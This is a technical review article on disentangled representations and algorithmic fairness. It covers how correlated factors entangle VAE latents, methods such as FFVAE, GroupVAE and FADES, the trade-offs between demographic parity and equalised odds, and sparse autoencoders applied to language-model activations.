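| Images | Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
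|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Object size, viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Shapes3D | Object colour, object size | 0.29 | 0.28 | – | – |
| Shapes3D | Object colour, viewing angle | 0.25 | 0.23 | – | – |
| dSprites | Orientation, horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| MPI3D | Two joints of the robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The median score for the other pairs hardly changed with the strength of the correlation. The effect was large on Shapes3D, where weak correlation did much less harm than strong. It was much smaller on dSprites and on the robot arm, whose joints the models had not separated well even without correlation. The score for size and viewing angle rose from 0.05 to 0.41 for β-TCVAE, which directly penalises dependence between latents.

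The latents also mixed the factors in the way the disc example predicts. Among the 180 models trained on Shapes3D with the strongest correlation between size and viewing angle, the one with the highest DCI Disentanglement score had two latents that each changed both factors. Changing one latent moved size and angle along the line on which most of the data lay, and changing the other moved them across it.

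The usual disentanglement scores showed no clear trend as the correlation grew, so anyone relying on them could easily have missed the problem. The scores average over all the factors, most of which were still independent. When Träuble and colleagues computed them for just the correlated pair, which is the pair that matters for fairness, only DCI Disentanglement clearly showed the mixing.

Unfairness between the two correlated factors also rose with the strength of the correlation. Träuble and colleagues measured it with the total variation score from the 2019 fairness study, but for this pair alone. Locatello and colleagues describe the score as comparing predictions after someone sets the sensitive factor to different values, so it shows whether the predicted size of an object changes when only the viewing angle changes. It doesn't measure the gap between groups in the correlated population,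 where even perfect predictions of size would differ between viewing angles. The result also doesn't show how much of the added unfairness came from less accurate predictions.

### Correcting a trained model with a few labels

The entangled models had still learned a lot about the two factors. The Shapes3D model that mixed size and viewing angle across two latents could reconstruct objects with combinations of the two that never occurred in training. It also placed these objects in its latent space by continuing the pattern of the training examples. This suggests that the latents contain the information about both factors, but that their axes need to be rotated to line up with the factors.

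Träuble and colleagues did this with labels for the two correlated factors. They used the labels to find the two latents that mattered most for those factors, fitted a linear regression from the latents to the factors, and replaced the latents with the regression's predictions. For the discs, the regression would learn that

$$z_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\sqrt{3.6}\,c_1 - \sqrt{0.4}\,c_2\big),$$

and the equivalent formula for $z_2$, which takes very few examples. On Shapes3D with the strongest correlation between size and viewing angle, 100 labelled images reduced the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17. A thousand brought it to 0.15, and 10,000 gave no further gain. With the next strongest correlation, 100 labels took the score from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the 0.08 of the other pairs.

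The linear correction can fail if the model has spread the two factors over more than two latents, or if a factor has no natural order, as with colour. For such cases, Träuble and colleagues replaced the regression with a small neural network and used 1,000 labels. This lowered the score from 0.30 to 0.16 for colour and size, but only from 0.25 to 0.20 for colour and viewing angle. They drew the labelled images from a version of the data without the correlation. Doing the same with data about people would require finding and labelling many people with the rarest combinations of the two factors.

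Race has no natural order either, so the less successful of the two corrections is the one that applies to it. Both corrections also need the sensitive attribute for at least some people, whereas disentanglement was originally appealing because it might work when nobody had recorded that attribute.

### Training on pairs of related examples

The other remedy needs no factor labels. It uses the method from *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, which trains on pairs of pictures that differ in only some factors. For each latent, the method computes the KL divergence between the encoder's distributions for the two pictures. It treats a latent as shared if its divergence is below the midpoint between the largest and smallest divergences for that pair. It then averages the two distributions of each shared latent, so the decoder has to rebuild both pictures from the same value.

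This encourages the model to separate the factors. Suppose two discs differ only in size. If the latents store the sum and the difference of size and brightness, both latents differ between the discs, and averaging either of them makes the reconstruction worse. If brightness has its own latent, the model can average that latent without making the reconstruction worse.

The paper that introduced the method proves that such pairs of pictures determine the factors, up to reordering and rescaling, but the proof assumes that the factors are independent. Träuble and colleagues therefore had to test the method on correlated data. In their main experiment, with 360 models on Shapes3D, the two pictures in each pair differed in one factor. When that factor was one of the two correlated ones, they drew its new value from those that normally occur with the other factor's value. The two pictures then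 differed only slightly, and the correlation held throughout the training data.

Even so, many of the models reached a perfect DCI Disentanglement score, regardless of how strong the correlation was. Unfairness between the correlated factors fell drastically and was sometimes zero. Another 1,020 models, trained on pairs that sometimes broke the correlation, gave similar results. This is strong evidence that models can learn disentangled representations from correlated data, at least on simple images.

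The pairs can be hard to obtain. Two neighbouring frames from a video of a robot arm are suitable because most things stay the same between them. But Träuble and colleagues warn that where fairness is at stake, it may be impossible to intervene on attributes such as a person's sex or race. For example, nobody can photograph the same person as a man and as a woman with everything else unchanged.

Using edited photographs to get round this problem still requires someone to decide what the edit should change. *CAD-VAE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with separate blocks of latents for the target, the sensitive attribute, the information these two share, and everything else. Replacing the sensitive and shared blocks of a face with those of a person of the other sex added make-up to women and moustaches to men. A new model trained on such pairs would learn to treat make-up as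 part of being a woman, whereas one trained on edits that left make-up unchanged would learn to treat it as a separate factor.

Some newer methods avoid the penalty on dependent latents. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) instead rewards latents that can be recombined into valid images. When one, two or three pairs of factors in Shapes3D were correlated, the method's DCI score fell only from 0.84 to about 0.80. This is encouraging, but the problem in the earlier study did not show up in this kind of overall score, and the paper reports no score for the correlated pairs alone. The experiment also used only three random seeds.

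### When perfect predictions violate demographic parity

Suppose training has succeeded completely. A bank wants to predict who will repay a loan, and 70% of one group and 30% of another would repay. One latent in the code matches this outcome exactly and depends on nothing else. A classifier that uses only this latent approves 70% of the first group and 30% of the second, so its demographic parity gap is 0.4. It still satisfies equalised odds, because in both groups it approves everyone who would repay and nobody who would default.

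No representation can remove this gap without causing errors. If the bank approves the same share $a$ of both groups, at least $|0.7 - a|$ of its decisions in the first group are wrong, and at least $|a - 0.3|$ in the second. The two error rates therefore sum to at least 0.4 for any $a$. For example, if the bank approves half of each group, it has to turn down at least two in seven of the people in the first group who would repay and approve at least two in seven of those in the second who would default. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* proves that, for any representation and classifier, demographic parity makes the two groups' error rates sum to at least the difference between their base rates.

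Hardt and colleagues consider this a serious flaw in demographic parity. They argue that a prediction that always matches the actual outcome can hardly be discriminatory. They also object that demographic parity can hide careless decisions about one group, as it can when the attribute and target are independent. They proposed equalised odds partly because it always permits perfect predictions.

In practice, how much accuracy a classifier loses by meeting demographic parity depends on how many errors it already makes. On the census data, *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* reports that an ordinary network had a parity gap of 18.9 percentage points between men and women and misclassified 15.7% of people. The researchers added a second network that tried to guess a person's sex from the first network's internal representation, and penalised the first network when the guesses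 were good. This reduced the gap to 3.2 points and raised the error rate only to 16.6%. A penalty ten times as heavy removed almost none of the remaining gap but raised the error rate to 20.1%.

The right criterion depends on why the groups differ. If the recorded outcomes reflect past discrimination, a classifier that predicts them perfectly will reproduce that discrimination while satisfying equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues prove that situations calling for different judgements about fairness can have the same joint distribution of outcomes, groups and predictions, so these statistics alone can't settle the question. Someone still has to make that judgement when the representation is disentangled.

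### Different latents for different kinds of fairness

The choice of latents matters more when predictions are imperfect, as most real ones are. In the independent case, a classifier could ignore the sensitive latent because it carried no information about the target. With correlated data, that latent helps predict the target whenever the target's own latent is unreliable.

Suppose the bank's target latent is right for only 60% of the people who would repay and 60% of those who would default, in both groups. If the groups are equally large, the bank is right 60% of the time when it uses only this latent and 70% of the time when it uses only group membership. The most accurate classifier that has both latents ignores the target latent and approves everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. The table gives each figure for the first group and then the second.

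| Classifier | Accuracy overall | Approved | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect target latent | 100% | 70% / 30% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Unreliable target latent alone | 60% | 54% / 46% | 60% / 60% | 40% / 40% |
| Unreliable target latent and sensitive latent | 70% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

The code in the last row is as disentangled as the one above it, but its predictions are as unfair as possible by both demographic parity and equalised odds. Disentanglement makes the sensitive latent easy to leave out, but a classifier trained for accuracy tends to use it, so someone has to identify and remove it. Models such as FFVAE are designed for this and give each recorded attribute its own latent.

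Even removing it satisfies only some notions of fairness. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) lists a third common criterion, *sufficiency*, which requires that people who receive the same prediction have the same chance of the predicted outcome, whatever their group. The unreliable target latent does not meet this criterion, because 78% of the people the bank approves on that basis in the first group repay, compared with only 39% in the second. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* cites a theorem that when base rates differ, no imperfect yes-or-no classifier can satisfy both sufficiency and equalised odds. A perfect classifier can satisfy both, as *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) also makes clear, although it may still violate demographic parity.

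Demographic parity can even require an entangled latent. Return to the discs with a correlation of 0.8, and let size be the target and brightness the sensitive attribute. A latent equal to size satisfies equalised odds, because brightness makes no difference to it once the true size is known. But it is correlated with brightness, so predictions based on it generally violate demographic parity. To satisfy that condition, one can subtract the part of size that brightness predicts:

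$$c = \frac{z_1 - 0.8\,z_2}{0.6}.$$

This latent is statistically independent of brightness, so any prediction based on it alone satisfies demographic parity. However, it is entangled, because it is a function of both size and brightness, and it retains only 36% of the variance in size. When size and brightness are independent, there is nothing to subtract, so one latent can be disentangled and also satisfy demographic parity.

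### Disentanglement for dependent factors

Part of the trouble might be that some definitions of disentanglement assume independent factors. Almudévar and Ortega propose one that doesn't. Each latent should be *minimal*, meaning that once its factor is known, the latent carries no further information about the picture. It should also be *sufficient*, meaning that once the latent is known, the picture carries no further information about the factor. (This is different from the fairness criterion called sufficiency.) A latent for the shape of fruit may then carry information about colour, but only the information that shape itself carries.

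For fairness, the important consequence is that a minimal latent $c_y$ for the target satisfies

$$I(c_y;\, s \mid y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information. In other words, the latent is independent of the sensitive attribute among people with the same outcome. Any prediction computed from $c_y$ alone is then independent of the attribute in the same sense, which is exactly equalised odds. The new definition therefore explains which kind of fairness a disentangled target latent can guarantee. It gives no such guarantee for demographic parity, except when the target and the attribute are independent.

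If a latent were sufficient as well as minimal, the argument that a classifier can ignore the sensitive latent would also hold, because nothing else in the code could improve the prediction. But the two requirements can conflict. In the loan example with the unreliable latent, knowing a person's group improves the predictions, so a sufficient latent would have to include information about the group and would not be minimal. Almudévar and Ortega avoid this conflict by assuming that the picture fully determines every factor. That is reasonable for the shape of a fruit, but a loan application does not determine whether someone will repay.

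Their definition improves measurement. In a test with artificial codes in which every latent matched exactly one factor, MIG fell short of its maximum when the factors were dependent, while the new scores for minimality and sufficiency stayed at 1. But the new scores also rise when the factors become more dependent, even if the latents mix them as much as before. Almudévar and Ortega intend this, since most of the information in a mixed latent can then be attributed to either factor. This is a drawback for fairness, because a latent that mixes the target with a closely correlated sensitive attribute could score well. The scores also require factor labels and can't currently serve as a training objective.

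Ma and colleagues instead give the information shared by the target and the sensitive attribute its own block of latents. Their classifier predicts the target from the target block and the shared block, and training needs labels for both the target and the sensitive attribute. They compared their model with six other methods on four image datasets, with tasks such as predicting whether a person is smiling while treating sex as sensitive. Their model had the smallest violation of equalised odds on all four datasets, but on each of them at least one other method had a smaller violation of demographic parity. In the smiling task, the lowest demographic parity violation was 0.051, compared with 0.112 for their model. However, the method that achieved it had an equalised odds violation of 0.074 and an accuracy of 84%, compared with 0.021 and 92% for their model.

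## Giving each recorded sensitive attribute its own latent

Disentanglement makes a sensitive latent easy to delete, but someone still has to find it, and models trained on correlated data tend to spread the attribute over several latents. Researchers who have labels for the attribute can decide in advance which latent will hold it. *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) does this with the Flexibly Fair VAE (FFVAE), which gives each recorded sensitive attribute its own latent.

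Earlier methods, such as *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (2015), remove known attributes from the whole code during training. Such a code can serve many prediction tasks, but fairness for a different attribute requires training a new encoder. Three recorded attributes give seven possible sets to remove, and ten give 1,023. FFVAE needs only one encoder, because the user chooses what to remove after training.

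Sets of sensitive attributes matter because a classifier can treat each attribute fairly and still be unfair to a combination of them. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply to a bank, half of each sex are under 60, and the bank approves all the younger men and older women but no one else. It approves half of each sex and half of each age group, so the parity gap is zero for both sex and age, yet it turns down every younger woman.

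### How the Flexibly Fair VAE works

The encoder divides the code into sensitive latents $b_1, \dots, b_k$, one for each yes-or-no attribute $s_1, \dots, s_k$, and a block $r$ for everything else. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(r,b|x)}\big[\log p(x|r,b) + \alpha \log p(s|b)\big] - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(r,b)\,\Big\|\,q(r)\prod_j q(b_j)\Big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(r,b|x)\,\|\,p(r,b)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards accurate prediction of each attribute from its own latent. A fixed function, the logistic, converts each sensitive latent $b_j$ into a probability, so $b_j = 0$ gives 50% and $b_j = 2$ gives 88%. The third term penalises dependence among the sensitive latents and between them and $r$. It resembles FactorVAE's penalty but treats $r$ as a single block, so the latents within it may depend on one another. The last term is the usual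 VAE penalty. The numbers α and γ set the weights of the second and third terms.

After training, the user freezes the encoder, deletes $b_j$ or replaces it with random noise, and trains an ordinary classifier on what remains. For fairness with respect to a combination of attributes, the user deletes all the corresponding latents. The encoder needs only $x$, so the system can make decisions about people without being given their sensitive attributes. This is useful where the law or privacy concerns prevent an organisation from asking for them. But training requires labels for those attributes, so the method can't protect people against bias involving an attribute that nobody recorded.

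### What deleting a latent guarantees

Deleting the latent $b_j$ gives demographic parity provided that $b_j$ completely determines the attribute and the rest of the code is independent of $b_j$. The rest of the code is then independent of the attribute too, and so is any prediction computed from it. The third term penalises joint dependence as well as dependence between pairs, which extends the guarantee to combinations of attributes. In the bank example, a latent that identified younger men and older women would be independent of sex and of age separately, but not of the two together.

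If $b_j$ reveals only part of the attribute, the rest of the code can leak the remainder. Suppose $b_j$ and one latent in $r$ are independent standard Gaussians, and a person belongs to group 1 exactly when the sum of the two latents is positive. The independence penalty is zero, but the sign of the other latent still predicts the group correctly 75% of the time after $b_j$ is deleted.

Replacing $b_j$ with noise doesn't fix this. *FairNVT* (2026) adds noise to the sensitive part of an image model's code. It shows that complete randomisation gives independence in an idealised case, but only by assuming the other part is already independent of the attribute. *FairDRL-ST* (2025), a method for predicting how people move around, targets the leak more directly by training a predictor to recover the attribute from the non-sensitive latents and penalising the encoder when the predictor succeeds.

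The conditions conflict when two sensitive attributes are correlated, because latents that reveal them exactly must be correlated too. FFVAE also doesn't produce a disentangled code in the usual sense, since $r$ can mix any number of factors, and must do so when the data is correlated. For the discs whose size and brightness had a correlation of 0.8, the latent that satisfied demographic parity was size minus the part predictable from brightness, which depends on both factors. FFVAE's penalty favours this kind of latent.

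### Results on shapes, neighbourhoods and faces

Creager and colleagues first tested FFVAE on a version of dSprites in which shape and horizontal position were correlated. They trained the encoder with labels for shape and scale, then trained a small neural network to predict which half of the picture the object was in. With shape as the sensitive attribute, FFVAE almost eliminated the parity gap and lost very little accuracy. The other models reduced the gap by at most about 0.05. With scale, which was unrelated to position, every model was accurate and fair.

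The small loss of accuracy partly reflects the design of the data. The researchers drew shape $i$ (numbered 0 to 2) and position $k$ (numbered 0 to 31) with probability

$$p(i,k) \propto \frac{i}{3} + \left(\frac{k}{32}\right)^3.$$

Under this rule, more than nine in ten squares are in the right half, compared with fewer than two in three ellipses and hearts, so a perfect classifier would have a parity gap of about 0.3. But only about one image in seven shows a square, so someone who knew the shapes could close the gap by misclassifying about 30% of the squares, which would lower accuracy by only four percentage points. FFVAE came close to parity even though it was not given the shape of a new image.

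The second data set, Communities and Crime, contains about 120 statistics on each of 1,994 US neighbourhoods. The target was the rate of violent crime. The sensitive attributes, which were correlated with one another, were the share of residents who were Black, the average income of Black residents, and the share of residents who did not speak English well. FFVAE was generally more accurate than the other models, but it did not have the best trade-off between accuracy and parity for every combination of attributes. FactorVAE, which uses no attribute labels in training, tended to be the best of the other models.

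The hardest test used CelebA, which has more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. Creager and colleagues treated "chubby", "eyeglasses" and "male" as sensitive and predicted heavy make-up. They compared FFVAE with a β-VAE on the three attributes and on all 12 combinations of two of them, and neither model was better overall. For men without glasses, one of the combinations, FFVAE was more accurate at every level of parity. For people who were neither chubby nor wearing glasses, FFVAE found no solution with a small parity gap.

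### Noise that hides the attribute

One detail of the CelebA experiment casts doubt on what the parity results mean. Creager and colleagues trained the classifier on random values drawn from each latent's bell curve, with a fresh draw for each batch of images, rather than on the latents' means, which people normally use as the code. When they used the means, accuracy rose, but they called the resulting parity gap "very unfavorable".

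So the means still contained information about the sensitive attributes, which the noise had obscured. The independence penalty can miss such information because it applies to the noisy values. Suppose the mean of one latent is 0.2 for men and −0.2 for women, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A classifier given one noisy value can predict the person's sex correctly only 58% of the time, while one given the mean is always right. Even without the mean, averaging 100 noisy encodings of the same photograph would raise the accuracy to 98%.

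In 2019, Locatello and colleagues found a similar mismatch between noisy values and means. This matters for fairness because an organisation that gives the encoder to others can't assume they will keep the noise, especially as removing it makes their classifiers more accurate. If a classifier does use noisy codes, the same photograph may get a different answer each time. Any test of whether a code leaks an attribute should therefore include the means.

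### What the labels and the separation contribute

FFVAE adds a label term and an independence term to an ordinary VAE. To test whether it needs both, Creager and colleagues compared it on dSprites with a version without the independence term (γ = 0) and with FactorVAE, which is roughly FFVAE without the label term (α = 0). Neither model reduced the gap for shape by more than about 0.05.

Without the independence term, the model can put one copy of the attribute in $b_j$, which satisfies the label term, and leave another in $r$. Deleting $b_j$ then removes only the first copy. Without the label term, no latent is reserved for the attribute, so the researchers deleted the one most correlated with it. The correlated discs illustrate why this fails. If a VAE stores the sum and the difference of size and brightness, the sum is the latent most correlated with brightness. Deleting it removes 90%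 of the variance in size, yet the difference still has a correlation of 0.32 with brightness.

The labels also helped to separate the attribute from the rest of the code. As α increased, a classifier predicted shape less accurately from the remaining latents. Even at α = 0, it was slightly less accurate than a classifier given the other true factors, including position, so the remaining latents revealed less about shape than those factors do. This difference grew with α, as did the Mutual Information Gap. Raising γ improved the Mutual Information Gap only when α was at least 300. At lower values of α, it tended to make the score worse, probably because training became unstable.

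This is good evidence that the two terms work together, at least on simple images. But the right balance between them is hard to know in advance. *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness* (2020) reimplemented FFVAE for a comparison and found the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness at α = 200. On CelebA, the labels did not give FFVAE a consistent advantage over the β-VAE, and Creager and colleagues think the labels mainly helped it predict the target.

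The experiment does not test using the labels to remove the attribute from the entire code instead of giving it a latent. If that worked equally well, the only benefit of separation would be being able to choose later which attributes to remove.

### Learning from pairs of images

Tran, Khasahmadi and colleagues (2021), in *Group-Disentangled Representation Learning with Weakly-Supervised Regularization*, tried to achieve the same separation with weaker supervision. Their model, GroupVAE, has one block of latents for the sensitive factors and another for the rest. It learns from pairs of images that share either their sensitive or their non-sensitive values. If two images share their sensitive values, for example, training penalises the KL divergence between the encoder's distributions for their sensitive blocks. Training alternates between the two kinds of pair, because with only one kind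 the model could satisfy the penalty by giving every image the same value for the penalised block.

GroupVAE does not use the labels directly, but making the pairs requires them. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs group labels for the whole data set, so it saves no labelling work compared with FFVAE.

They report that GroupVAE was fairer and more accurate than FFVAE on all three of their tasks. The table also includes an ordinary convolutional network trained directly on the target. The gap is the largest among the sensitive attributes tested.

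| Target | Method | Accuracy | Largest parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position (correlated dSprites) | Ordinary network | 99.0% | 0.002 |
| Position (correlated dSprites) | FFVAE | 98.6% | 0.004 |
| Position (correlated dSprites) | GroupVAE | 99.2% | 0.002 |
| "Bald" (CelebA) | Ordinary network | 98.5% | 0.95 |
| "Bald" (CelebA) | FFVAE | 97.8% | 0.04 |
| "Bald" (CelebA) | GroupVAE | 98.2% | 0.02 |
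| "Attractive" (CelebA) | Ordinary network | 79.9% | 0.15 |
| "Attractive" (CelebA) | FFVAE | 97.8% | 0.03 |
| "Attractive" (CelebA) | GroupVAE | 97.9% | 0.02 |

These figures are weak evidence. On dSprites, a network with no fairness method was 99% accurate and had almost no gap. That is possible only if position hardly depended on shape in the test images, so we can learn little about correlated data from this test.

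The CelebA results are stranger. A gap of 0.95 between men and women means that the network called at least 95% of one sex bald and at most 5% of the other. It could still be right 98% of the time only if nearly all the men in the photographs were bald. For "attractive", the two fair codes beat the ordinary network by 18 percentage points. Such a large gain is hard to believe, because a code can't contain more information about the target than the image it came from, though a better code might make that information easier to use. Both accuracies are also almost the same as those for "bald". The appendix confusingly lists heavy make-up as the target for the ordinary networks.

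### A shared block for correlated information

Later methods try to resolve the conflict between separating the attribute and predicting a correlated target. Jang and Wang (2024), in *FADES*, point out that if one block reveals the target exactly and another reveals the sensitive attribute exactly, the blocks must be as correlated as the target and the attribute are. When the two are correlated, training therefore cannot make the blocks both perfectly accurate and independent.

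FADES therefore adds a block $c_R$ for the information that the target and the attribute share. Park and colleagues had used a similar third block in 2020. FADES penalises

$$I(\hat{y};\, s \mid c_R) + I(\hat{s};\, y \mid c_R),$$

where $\hat{y}$ and $\hat{s}$ are the model's predictions of the target and the attribute. Once the shared block is known, the predicted target should reveal nothing more about the attribute, and vice versa. A further term stops the model from satisfying this trivially by putting everything in the shared block. The final classifier receives only the target block.

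Jang and Wang compared FADES with five other methods. FFVAE, GVAE and ODVAE also separate the attribute from the rest of the code. GVAE uses extra classifiers to detect and remove leaks between blocks, and ODVAE gives its blocks prior distributions centred in perpendicular directions. FairDisCo and FairFactorVAE try to remove the attribute from the whole code. The task was to predict whether a person was smiling (CelebA), was over 35 (UTKFace, another set of face photographs) or earned more than $50,000 (the 1994 census data). Sex was the sensitive attribute in all three datasets. Each cell gives accuracy, then the violation of equalised odds, then the parity gap.

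| Method | CelebA | UTKFace | Census |
|---|---|---|---|
| FADES | 91.8% / 0.032 / 0.125 | 80.2% / 0.057 / 0.102 | 84.5% / 0.096 / 0.162 |
| GVAE | 91.9% / 0.049 / 0.133 | 81.9% / 0.207 / 0.197 | 85.1% / 0.112 / 0.182 |
| FFVAE | 89.1% / 0.075 / 0.071 | 76.7% / 0.271 / 0.206 | 80.2% / 0.063 / 0.092 |
| ODVAE | 88.5% / 0.038 / 0.101 | 73.7% / 0.167 / 0.212 | 79.2% / 0.257 / 0.163 |
| FairDisCo | 83.9% / 0.074 / 0.051 | 76.6% / 0.266 / 0.200 | 80.1% / 0.129 / 0.136 |
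| FairFactorVAE | 91.4% / 0.055 / 0.136 | 72.0% / 0.096 / 0.137 | 78.3% / 0.096 / 0.128 |

FADES does best on UTKFace, where it is far fairer than GVAE and only slightly less accurate. Elsewhere the choice depends on the fairness criterion. On CelebA and the census data, FFVAE has a smaller parity gap than FADES but is three to four points less accurate. GVAE is slightly more accurate than FADES on all three data sets, although Jang and Wang write that FADES consistently has the best accuracy. They also tuned every method for equalised odds, which disadvantages FFVAE because its designers aimed for demographic parity.

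FADES trains its encoder with target labels, whereas FFVAE, as Creager and colleagues designed it, does not. This probably explains some of the difference in accuracy. But FADES also loses much of FFVAE's flexibility, because it needs a new encoder for each new target.

Comparing FFVAE with FairDisCo in the table gives a rough test of whether the attribute needs its own latent. The two are almost equally accurate on UTKFace and on the census data. They are also about equally unfair on UTKFace, but on the census data FFVAE violates equalised odds half as much and has a smaller parity gap. On CelebA, FFVAE is five points more accurate but has a slightly larger parity gap. These results are weak evidence for giving the attribute its own latent, because the two methods differ in many other ways.

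Jang and Wang tested separation more directly with coloured handwritten digits. In training, 70% of the images of each digit had that digit's usual colour, while in the test images colour was unrelated to the digit. They used classifiers to check whether each model's reconstruction of a test image still showed the right digit and colour. FADES kept the right digit 93% of the time and the right colour 95% of the time, compared with 77% and 91% for FFVAE. A shared block may therefore help a model handle combinations that were rare in training.

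Ma and colleagues, whose model also has a shared block, later compared it with the same six methods in a paper published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. Their table is not a fully independent check on the earlier one, because the CelebA figures for FairDisCo and FairFactorVAE are identical in the two papers. More worryingly, five of their fairness figures for coloured digits match, to three decimal places, those Jang and Wang gave for the same methods on the census data. Such a coincidence between unrelated tasks is very unlikely, so it is safer to disregard the digit results until someone repeats them.

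### Comparison with methods that don't separate the code

A practitioner has simpler options than a disentangling VAE. In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict the sensitive attribute from the code, and the encoder learns to prevent this. Reweighting gives more weight in training to rare combinations of group and outcome, such as women with high incomes. Adjusted thresholds leave the model unchanged and use a different cut-off score for each group, but this requires knowing each person's group when making the decision.

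The best-known adversarial method for fair codes is LAFTR, from *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018). Its four authors also worked on FFVAE. LAFTR can aim at demographic parity or equalised odds, depending on its adversary's training objective, whereas FFVAE aims only at demographic parity. LAFTR's codes can also be used to predict targets that were not part of its training. Creager's thesis, *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, describes an experiment that used LAFTR's code for medical records in ten new prediction tasks. The thesis presents both methods in the same chapter but tests them separately. Unlike LAFTR, FFVAE lets users choose the sensitive attributes after training.

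The census data allow a rough comparison across papers. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* used adversarial training and reports a parity gap of 0.032 at 83.4% accuracy. In Jang and Wang's table, FFVAE is less accurate (80.2%) and has a gap almost three times as large (0.092). FADES is slightly more accurate than the adversarially trained network, but its gap of 0.162 is close to the 0.189 of a network with no fairness method. About a quarter of the people in this data set had high incomes, so predicting a low income for everyone would be about 75% accurate with no gap, which makes FFVAE's result look even weaker.

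Data preparation may differ between the papers, and Jang and Wang did not tune their methods for parity. Even so, the differences in results are large enough that anyone proposing a disentangling method for demographic parity should show that it outperforms an adversarial method on the same data.

The papers on disentangling methods rarely make this comparison. In their main experiments, Creager, Tran, Jang, Ma and their colleagues include neither reweighting nor adjusted thresholds, and most of the methods they compare against are other VAEs. Research on other kinds of fair representation often leaves out disentangling methods. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) tests its method on CelebA against LAFTR and several other non-disentangling methods, but no disentangling VAE. *Privacy for Fairness* (2024) does include FFVAE, as a baseline for another method. Its baselines also include CFAIR, which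 aligns the codes of different groups without giving the attribute its own latent. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) reports the best accuracy and equalised odds among the methods it tested on two face data sets and two tabular ones, including the census data.

Another alternative is to correct the codes after training. *Multi-Output Distributional Fairness via Post-Processing* (2024) starts with a model that has learned 128 latents from unlabelled CelebA photographs, then changes the codes so that their distribution is more similar across groups. A simple classifier can predict many attributes at once from the corrected codes. The method achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and parity than an earlier correction of the same kind. Like FFVAE, it produces one code for many targets, but it doesn't have to separate the sensitive attribute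 during training.

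## Separated features extracted from large trained models

The methods described so far train a new encoder to keep properties apart. With large language models, researchers start with a network that has already been trained and want to know what its internal numbers mean and whether it uses a person's race or sex. Each layer of such a model turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, called its *activations*. The individual entries, called neurons, tend to respond to several unrelated things, so the activations are entangled.

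A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that rewrites one layer's activations as a much longer list of latents, most of which are zero for any given token. Researchers call these latents *features* and hope each one represents a single concept.

### Sparsity instead of independence

Why use more features than neurons? Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual reason, the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the space of activations. This can work if only a few properties are present at once. For activations $h$, an SAE computes features $z$ and a reconstruction $\hat{h}$:

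$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $f$ sets many entries to zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature adds to the activations. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1\big],$$

where $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the features' absolute values and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest features. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, Korznikov and colleagues turned 2,304 activations into 73,728 features, with between 80 and 320 active at a time.

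The VAE methods are designed for a different goal, which is to make the latents independent. Cunningham defines a disentangled encoder as one whose code distribution factors across the latents, $p(c) = \prod_j p_j(c_j)$, and FactorVAE's penalty encourages this condition. Sparse features need not satisfy it. Features for "Paris" and "France" might each be active in one sentence in a thousand, but mostly in the same sentences, which makes them strongly dependent. Independent variables need not be sparse either. The size and brightness of the discs are independent Gaussians, so they are almost never zero.

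Sparsity also favours particular axes, unlike a Gaussian $p(c)$. Suppose only one of two features is active, so the code is (1, 0) and its absolute values sum to 1. Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives (0.71, −0.71) and raises the sum to 1.41, so the penalty favours the original axes. But if the two features are always active together, the code is (1, 1) and the sum is 2. The same rotation gives (1.41, 0) and lowers the sum to 1.41, so the penalty favours a single feature that mixes the two. Properties that usually occur together can therefore become entangled in an SAE as well as in a VAE.

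*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes two other common failures. In *splitting*, an SAE spreads one concept over several features. In *absorption*, a specialised feature activates in place of a broader one in some cases. For example, a feature for nurses might encode that a person is female while the feature for "female" stays at zero. Someone who saw that zero could wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the person's sex.

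### What happens when one feature changes

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that look separate can also be changed separately. They used grammar rules to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences with four known concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). A typical sentence is "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings." They could also set the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain in the training sentences anywhere from 0 to 1.

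They trained four kinds of SAE on the activations of Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. ReLU SAEs use the penalty above, and Top-K SAEs keep a fixed number of features. SpADE makes weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged in the activations. Sparse shift autoencoders learn from the difference between two sentences' activations. For comparison, they used published SAEs trained on ordinary text, an untrained SAE, the neurons themselves and linear *probes*, which are logistic regressions trained with labels to detect a concept.

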